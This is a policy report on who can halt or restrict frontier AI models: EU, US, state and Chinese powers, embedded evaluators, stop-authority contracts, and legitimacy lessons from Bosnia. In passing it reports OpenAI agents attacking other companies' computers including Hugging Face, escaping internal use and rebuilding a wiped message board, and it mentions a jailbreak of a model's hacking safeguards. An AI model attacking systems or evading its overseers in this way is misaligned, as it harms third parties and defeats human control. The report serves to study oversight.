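The law explicitly requires only that removal be "necessary and appropriate", not that the Commission try the milder measures first. But EU measures must be proportionate, so a court would probably ask why extra safeguards were not enough. The Commission can also settle a case by accepting a developer's promises and making them binding.

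Before the Commission imposes a measure, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, the Commission can act immediately and hear the developer afterwards. It must give reasons, and the developer can go to court. Although Article 93 uses the word "requests", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation.

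The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies did too, and stresses that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

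After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies' computers, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. No evaluation, fine or removal under these powers is publicly known.

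The EU's powers work best on models already on sale. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model before release, but developers do not need permission to launch. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But a recall would do little about a model that a company in California uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped. A withdrawal also applies only in the EU, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

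Lawmakers can go further by banning a whole category of AI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The authorities do not have to prove a systemic risk to enforce the ban, but lawmakers had to agree in advance that the harm was unacceptable. Lawmakers have not reached a similar agreement on how capable a model may be at hacking or biology.

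National regulators can act under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month. OpenAI could satisfy the authority by changing its privacy notices and user controls. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It issued both orders on privacy grounds rather than because of dangerous capabilities.

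### Export controls in the United States

American federal law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. Giving such technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. On 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier.

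According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not give details of the national security concern. The company switched off both models for every customer that day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that it did not try to sort customers by nationality. The order became a worldwide shutdown partly because Anthropic had no quick way to apply it more narrowly. A developer that already checked its users' citizenship might have been able to keep serving Americans.

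The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and outsiders have not seen the government's full evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the decision followed a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

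The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export law and a regulation that allows it to impose a licence requirement by letter (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). That regulation is meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence agencies, so it is an awkward fit for concerns about a jailbreak. The 2018 law largely exempts such decisions from the court review that government agencies usually face. Anthropic therefore had no easy appeal, and it did not get the hearing that EU law normally provides.

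In late June the department let selected companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes led to the reversal. It is therefore hard to say whether the shutdown made the model safer.

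The episode also affected OpenAI. When it launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it initially limited access to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, while warning that this should not become normal. The government had not issued a formal order, but OpenAI had just seen what it could do to a rival. As with the golden share at US Steel, the possibility of a veto may have been enough to get the company to comply.

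Google, Microsoft and xAI had already voluntarily agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The center cannot forbid a release, but the Commerce Department can now respond to a bad test result with an export letter.

Export controls are fast, and they reach customers everywhere because the developer is in the United States. But they are a poor basis for routine safety oversight. They apply when a foreigner might get the technology, so they are much less useful against a model that is dangerous when Americans use it. The government also publishes no standard that a developer could meet in advance.

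### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Besides publishing a safety framework, they must do the following:

- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
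- send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can sue for fines. But the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer could publish an honest account of an alarming model, follow its own framework and release the model legally.

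New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act dropped the ban but requires disclosure. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

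Illinois's SB 315 appears to rely more on independent audits. An audit can reveal that a developer is ignoring its own framework, but nothing suggests that the bill lets an auditor or state official halt a release.

Two California bills deal with private certifiers and auditors of AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Without the certificate, it would lose that protection but could go on selling. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence, but would give them no say over releases. Neither bill became law in 2025. A California bill signed in 2026 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither is likely to have given anyone new powers by December 2026.

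These state laws require disclosure or audits and give nobody a veto. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more influence over OpenAI through their separate agreements with it, but those agreements don't apply to other developers.

The federal government may also try to limit what states can do. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its lawsuits and criminal cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the task force absorbs the work of a group formed in January on President Trump's orders to challenge state AI laws in court.

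### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge from September 2026, asks AI companies for internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to cover dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

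*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". The accord has no legal force, because no statute backs it and it sets no penalties. Each company hires its own auditor, who gets no power over releases from the accord. A company's own rules could give a board committee that power, but under the accord, the committee's only task is to ensure that the company fixes problems. It is unclear whether OpenAI's SSC would count as such a committee, since it is not a committee of the company's own board.

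Consumer law might offer an indirect way to enforce the accord's promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a company that announced an independent audit and never held one. Nobody has tested this argument on the accord. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

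On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The other leaders are the chair of the FTC, a defence under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office. The announcement gave the force no role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton can bring companies and agencies together, but he has no known power in this role to stop a model. Any such order would have to come from an agency with its own legal authority, such as the Commerce Department.

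The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director are running a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, is building a system through which developers can warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The force's leaders have said they will not tolerate "delayed notification" but have not specified the penalty.

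The companies agreed to some dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they should have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but not to judge the quality of its auditor.

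Congress could replace these promises with law. Members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, and some lawmakers want mandatory kill switches. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

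### China's approval before launch

China checks public AI services before they launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Officials call this a filing, but it works as a licence because the service cannot launch without it. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model usually completes a simpler local registration.

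The applicant tests its own model first. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Officials can run further tests before deciding.

These tests mainly concern what a model says, including political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A model could pass them and still be good at finding security flaws in software. The approval process is therefore strong evidence that a state can make developers wait, but weaker evidence that waiting protects anyone from catastrophic misuse.

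The delays can be long. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, but it does not regularly publish refusals, so it is hard to know how many models it has rejected or how many companies changed theirs to avoid rejection.

China's regulator can still inspect a service after launch, demand information about the training data and algorithm, and order a suspension if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. But the 2023 rules do not cover research or services that are unavailable to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory could use a powerful model internally or offer it only abroad without going through this process.

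### The powers compared

The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315 and the two California bills on private checkers.

| Holder | Power | Trigger | Before or after release | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information | Checking compliance with the AI Act | Mainly after | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| European Commission | Fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A breach, a misleading answer or refusal of access | Mainly after | None |
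| European Commission | Require changes; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A breach or serious systemic risk | Mainly after | None |
| Italy's data protection authority | Stop the use of residents' data | A breach of privacy law | Usually after | ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 |
| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence | A national security risk from foreign access | Either | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
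| California's attorney general | Sue for fines up to $1 million | A breach of SB 53 | After a breach | No known fine |
| New York officials | Demand reports and seek fines up to $3 million | A breach of the RAISE Act | After a breach | Not yet in force |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House Accord | Review controls, with no legal power from the accord | A company's own promise | Either | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
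| Cyberspace Administration of China | Refuse approval; suspend a service | A public service that could influence opinion | Both | Routine approvals since 2023 |

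## Should outside evaluators be able to stop a laboratory's work?

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside an AI laboratory with access like an employee's. By December 2026 Anthropic had given one team something close to that access, and OpenAI had agreed to several shorter and narrower assessments. None of these evaluators is known to have the power to halt a training run or a release. Some researchers want developers to give evaluators that power by contract, which a developer could sign long before Congress passes a law.

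### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down so that safety work can catch up. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

An Anthropic co-founder proposed that every frontier developer first give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. In later steps, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, followed by agreements with governments such as China's. Those limits would mean little unless someone could verify compliance. The Indian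 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts".

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

### What the evaluators can see

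Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

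METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has fewer ties of this kind. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

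Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less power. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
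- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is useful work, but it falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack channels, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a task that came first on Amodei's list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according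 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Evaluators can already embarrass a developer by criticizing its case for safety. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample (METR 2026). But a weak argument for safety does not prove that a model is dangerous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) describes METR as questioning a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. A contract that let evaluators halt work would have to specify whether a poor safety argument was enough or whether they needed evidence of danger.

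### Turning an evaluator into a supervisor

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervisors have three things his evaluators lack: funding that the bank does not control, a known procedure for escalating disputes, and the power to act when that procedure fails. They regard an evaluator who can only work inside the laboratory and publish findings as an auditor, whose report arrives after the training run. They found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop its work.

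Their proposed supervisor would be a team inside each laboratory. All participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund, so that none paid its own examiners. The team would take a concern to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
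- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, which is a closed test environment

One person would hold this stop authority and not report to the chief executive, so the laboratory could not dismiss them. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and a reason, and both would become public. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

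Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to publish a map of who holds these powers and who can override them, but they don't settle who could override the supervisor. If the laboratory's own board could cancel a stop, the supervisor could only delay the work, although the publicity might still deter the board.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number would measure safety, since a long review can still be bad. But if building kept speeding up relative to checking, a laboratory might be starting new models before anyone had dealt with the problems in the last one. They call this backlog "review debt", and they want laboratories to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step.

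For now, they ask only that a laboratory publish who can stop its work from inside, who checks it from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer would need a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a way to stop the work that someone had used or tested. A laboratory that had never tested its way of stopping could say so. The contract would come later, followed eventually by a law.

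This order makes it easy for a laboratory to start, because the first step, publishing an organisation chart, does not slow the laboratory's work. For the same reason, that step would not hold back a dangerous model. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### The independent body

The independent body would have five to seven members. One would come from AI safety research, one from public health or another field with mature methods of accountability, one from institutional investment, one from law or supervision, and one from an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund that the body judges could have a seat. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Laboratories and large investors would fund the body, and none could supply more than 20% of its money.

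These terms protect members once they are in office, but Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say who would choose the first ones. The body's job is also unclear. In their outline of its terms, it would judge laboratories' published answers but would not evaluate models or have the power to stop anything. Elsewhere they expect it to decide what counts as a completed review and whether to extend an emergency stop. A body with one seat reserved for AI safety research would need technical staff to make those decisions, and the outline does not provide any.

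### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators and developers must hire one. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. California's SB 813 had a similar structure but would have made certification voluntary. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a United Nations scientific panel lists regulatory markets among its options for AI.

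Competition could improve oversight, because a private regulator that found a faster way to test for a danger would attract customers. But developers might prefer the most lenient regulator. The auditor Arthur Andersen signed the accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid it millions of dollars, and both firms collapsed.

The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the required outcome. This would work for accidents that happen often enough to track. But a lenient regulator of frontier models could have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. The government could prevent developers from shopping around by assigning each one a regulator, but this would remove much of the competition the system relies on.

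| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; it planned for nonprofits to use their own money | Mostly the company | Publication, for METR |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | All participating laboratories, through a pooled fund | The contract and the independent body | Halting three kinds of action |
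| Regulatory markets | Each developer pays the regulator it hires | The government | Depends on the licence |

### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule for an evaluator with stop authority is to halt when:

Probability of harm × size of harm > cost of delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a fault that would cause $50 billion of harm, and that holding a model back long enough to find and fix any fault costs $1 billion. Before any test, the expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the evaluator should let the release go ahead. A halt is worth it only if the chance of a fault is above 2%.

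Now suppose the evaluator has a test that catches 80% of faulty models but wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, ten are faulty, and the test catches eight of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound models. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is therefore 8 in 107, or 7.5%, and the expected harm is $3.7 billion. The evaluator should halt the work, even though more than nine in ten such halts will be unnecessary.

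| False alarms among sound models | Chance that a flagged model is faulty | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | $22 billion | Halt |
| 10% | 7.5% | $3.7 billion | Halt |
| 50% | 1.6% | $0.8 billion | Release |

The decision changes when the false alarm rate reaches about 40%.

Missed faults matter more when the possible harm is larger. If a fault would cause $500 billion of harm, the evaluator should halt whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.2%. A model that passes the original test still has a 0.22% chance of being faulty, so the evaluator should hold it back. If the test caught 90% of faulty models, that chance would fall to 0.11%, and the laboratory could release the model.

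The rule also helps explain why a developer and an outsider might disagree about the same evidence. Suppose the developer would bear the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster. At a 7.5% chance of a $50 billion disaster, the developer's expected loss is about $375 million, so it would rather release the model. An outside evaluator may have the opposite bias, because people would blame it for a disaster but it would pay nothing for a delay.

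Real evaluators would have to guess at most of these numbers. There have been too few disasters to show how often their tests miss a dangerous model, and people disagree about what price to put on mass deaths. But the rule still helps decide how long a stop should last. If a two-week hold costs $100 million and gives the evaluator time for a conclusive test, even an alarm from the evaluator with a 50% false alarm rate justifies it. This supports letting an evaluator impose a brief stop on modest evidence and requiring better evidence to extend it.

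### Speed and independence

An evaluator inside a laboratory could act on a warning before a regulator heard about it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wiped the message board its agents were using, but they built another within days of the evaluations restarting. An embedded evaluator with the power to stop work could have halted the evaluations then. But OpenAI's own engineers had full access and still took about two months to see how serious the first warning signs were, so that power would have helped only if the evaluator had been quicker to suspect trouble.

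The case for independent supervisors is that employees take a risk when they object. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. A supervisor whom the company could not dismiss would be freer to object, but would still need information from employees who are afraid to talk.

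Stopping work need not damage a company much, either, as the two delays that OpenAI's SSC requested suggest.

### Objections that a contract could meet

A contract could limit the damage from false alarms by setting a standard of evidence, a maximum length for each stop and a fast appeal. It could also require more evaluators as models became more capable. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that he expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. A team that small would probably miss real dangers more often than it raised false alarms.

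Leaks are harder to deal with. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a contract can protect some secrets while leaving the evaluator free to criticise. But judging a risk can require information that a company considers commercially vital. Someone who has the power to halt a training run arguably needs to see more than someone who writes a report about it, including the model architecture, which METR cannot see. The contract could let the supervisor stop work briefly if the company refuses to share information.

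A contract could solve only part of the liability problem. If a mistaken halt cost $1 billion, few nonprofits could pay, so the laboratory would have to promise not to sue over a decision made in good faith. But people harmed by a model that the evaluator had wrongly allowed could still sue, and only a law could limit their claims. Developers may also worry that an evaluator's notes will become evidence against them. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

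### Objections that need a law or joint action

A developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. In November Anthropic said it had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

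Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed. This would help if every laboratory wanted to slow down but feared being the only one to do so. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of an AI race that includes this situation and a less hopeful one, in which the leader pauses and the laggard works faster to catch up. A contract cannot restrain a laggard that refuses to sign it. An agreement among competitors to limit their pace might also break antitrust law, so Amodei has asked for a waiver.

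Even a laboratory that signed could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad when it faced an expensive stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business with a laboratory. That could restrain a laboratory that needed outside money and computing power, but Google, for example, has plenty of both.

Agreed tests also require joint action, because a contract sets a threshold only for the laboratories that sign it, and another group could choose a looser one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any policy of slowing AI to begin by specifying when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and to avoid penalising the more cautious laboratories. Companies may also treat legal tests as a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points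 out that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy.

Inspectors may have to work inside the laboratories to enforce any limit on AI research. The New Indian Express contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

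In November, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include embedded evaluators and limits on AI that builds its own successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models that failed independent safety tests, and a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research. Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators would monitor the laboratory, while the power to stop its work would belong to the government.

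A law would bind companies that refused to sign a contract, but it would also give officials a power they could misuse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker. Officials can also trust companies too much. Earlier in 2026, Amodei pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But that agency let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

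A statute could divide the power to stop work between an embedded evaluator and a public agency. The evaluator could stop work for a few days, after which it would resume unless the agency extended the stop and published its reasons. The evaluator could then act quickly on incomplete evidence, while a longer and more expensive stop would require a decision that a court could review.

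## What makes an outside override legitimate?

An override is legitimate if its holder has the right to decide, not just the ability. Legal authority helps to establish that right but does not settle it. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models had a legal basis but came without detailed reasons or a hearing, so an outsider could accept that it was lawful and still doubt that anyone should have such a power. Legitimacy also has practical value, because people will often carry out decisions they dislike if they accept the overseer's right to make them, rather than look for a way around them.

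### Three sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf identified two sources of democratic legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it affects have a say in it, usually through elections. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a good procedure. Decision-makers have it if they work competently and openly, are accountable for what they do, and listen to outside groups.

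These sources of legitimacy can only partly replace each other. Good results may make up for a lack of participation, and participation may make up for mediocre results. But Schmidt argues that the public will not accept bad results or the lack of a say because the procedure was good, and that a corrupt or biased procedure discredits both the results and the participation.

An outside override usually starts with little input legitimacy, because it lets someone overrule the people who would otherwise decide. Its defenders therefore tend to point to its results. Results are hard to point to in AI safety, where the best outcome is that a disaster never happens. An AI overseer would therefore have to rely heavily on its procedure, which according to Schmidt is not enough on its own to make an override legitimate.

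### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton agreement, which ended Bosnia's war in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the peace. Foreign governments choose this official through the Peace Implementation Council, and Bosnian voters have no say. At first the High Representative could only mediate, and wartime leaders kept stopping refugees from returning home.

In December 1997, at a conference in Bonn, the council welcomed the High Representative's intention to start making binding decisions. These "Bonn powers" let him impose laws when Bosnian politicians could not agree, and dismiss officials who in his view had broken their commitments under the treaty. Nobody amended the treaty, which already made him the final authority on its civilian terms. The council instead endorsed a very broad reading of those terms.

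Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, counted 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002. By the end of 2002, High Representatives had dismissed more than a hundred people. According to a Belfer Center commentary, Paddy Ashdown, a British politician who held the post from 2002, dismissed 60 elected politicians on 30 June 2004.

#### The case against the powers

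Knaus and Martin accepted that the early peace needed some coercion, but objected that the reasons for using the High Representative's powers kept changing. High Representatives first acted against broadcasts that incited violence, then nationalist parties, and later corruption and inefficient tax collection. Because the High Representative interpreted his own mandate, no one else had the authority to declare the emergency over.

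They also showed that unchecked power could, in effect, punish someone for trying to carry out the peace agreement. In 1999 the High Representative dismissed Mile Marceta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten him, and the dismissal order cited the attack and continuing threats as reasons he could not do his job.

The High Representative's office treated judges similarly. Investigating complaints had led to the dismissal of only six judges and prosecutors, so the office made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including judges with life tenure. This moved the burden of proof from the accuser to the judge. Few judges objected publicly, perhaps because the office had just suspended ten judges.

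In 2005 the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers, found that the powers had been good for Bosnia and decisive in letting people move freely around the country. But it called the arrangement "fundamentally incompatible" with democracy and harder to justify the longer it lasted. Bosnia's Constitutional Court could check whether the content of an imposed law was constitutional, but would not ask whether there had been good reason to impose it. People whom the High Representative dismissed could not appeal.

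#### The defence

*Speech by the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, to the Venice Commission* (2004) argues mainly from results. A million refugees had gone home, and the High Representative had imposed a common currency and common licence plates, which let people cross old front lines without revealing where they came from. Ashdown also said he was imposing fewer laws, and counted 69 laws or amendments in 2002, 42 in 2003 and three in 2004 up to October. His count covers only legislation, and the mass dismissal of June 2004 shows that he had not given up the power to remove officials.

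Other defenders argued that Bosnians had, in some form, consented. The office's *Letter to the Guardian by Julian Braithwaite, Director of Communications* pointed out that the Bosnian authorities had supported the office's creation. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, took the lack of protest against imposed laws and dismissals as a sign that most Bosnians tacitly agreed. That is weak evidence, because the official they would have been protesting against could end careers. But the Venice Commission did find wide public support for the powers, at least in the half of the country where mostly Bosniaks and Croats live.

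Ashdown later told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed with the commission's report, in the *Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*. The powers still remained in place for another two decades.

#### The position in 2026

Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, became High Representative in Bosnia in 2021. He annulled laws that he thought would lead Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, towards secession, and he made it a crime to defy his decisions. Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed annulled laws and lost his office in 2025 after a criminal trial. According to the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV, Republika Srpska's government complained to the United Nations that an unelected foreigner could now define crimes and cancel voters' choices. This description of Schmidt's powers is largely fair,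 although the government had its own interests in making the complaint.

Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bosnien-Beauftragter Schmidt kündigt Rücktritt an* (2026) relays unconfirmed reports that the Trump administration, which had lifted sanctions on Dodik, had pressed Schmidt to resign. Schmidt told Deutsche Welle that he was leaving to preserve agreement among the foreign governments that back the office (Kosmo's *Schmidt geht*).

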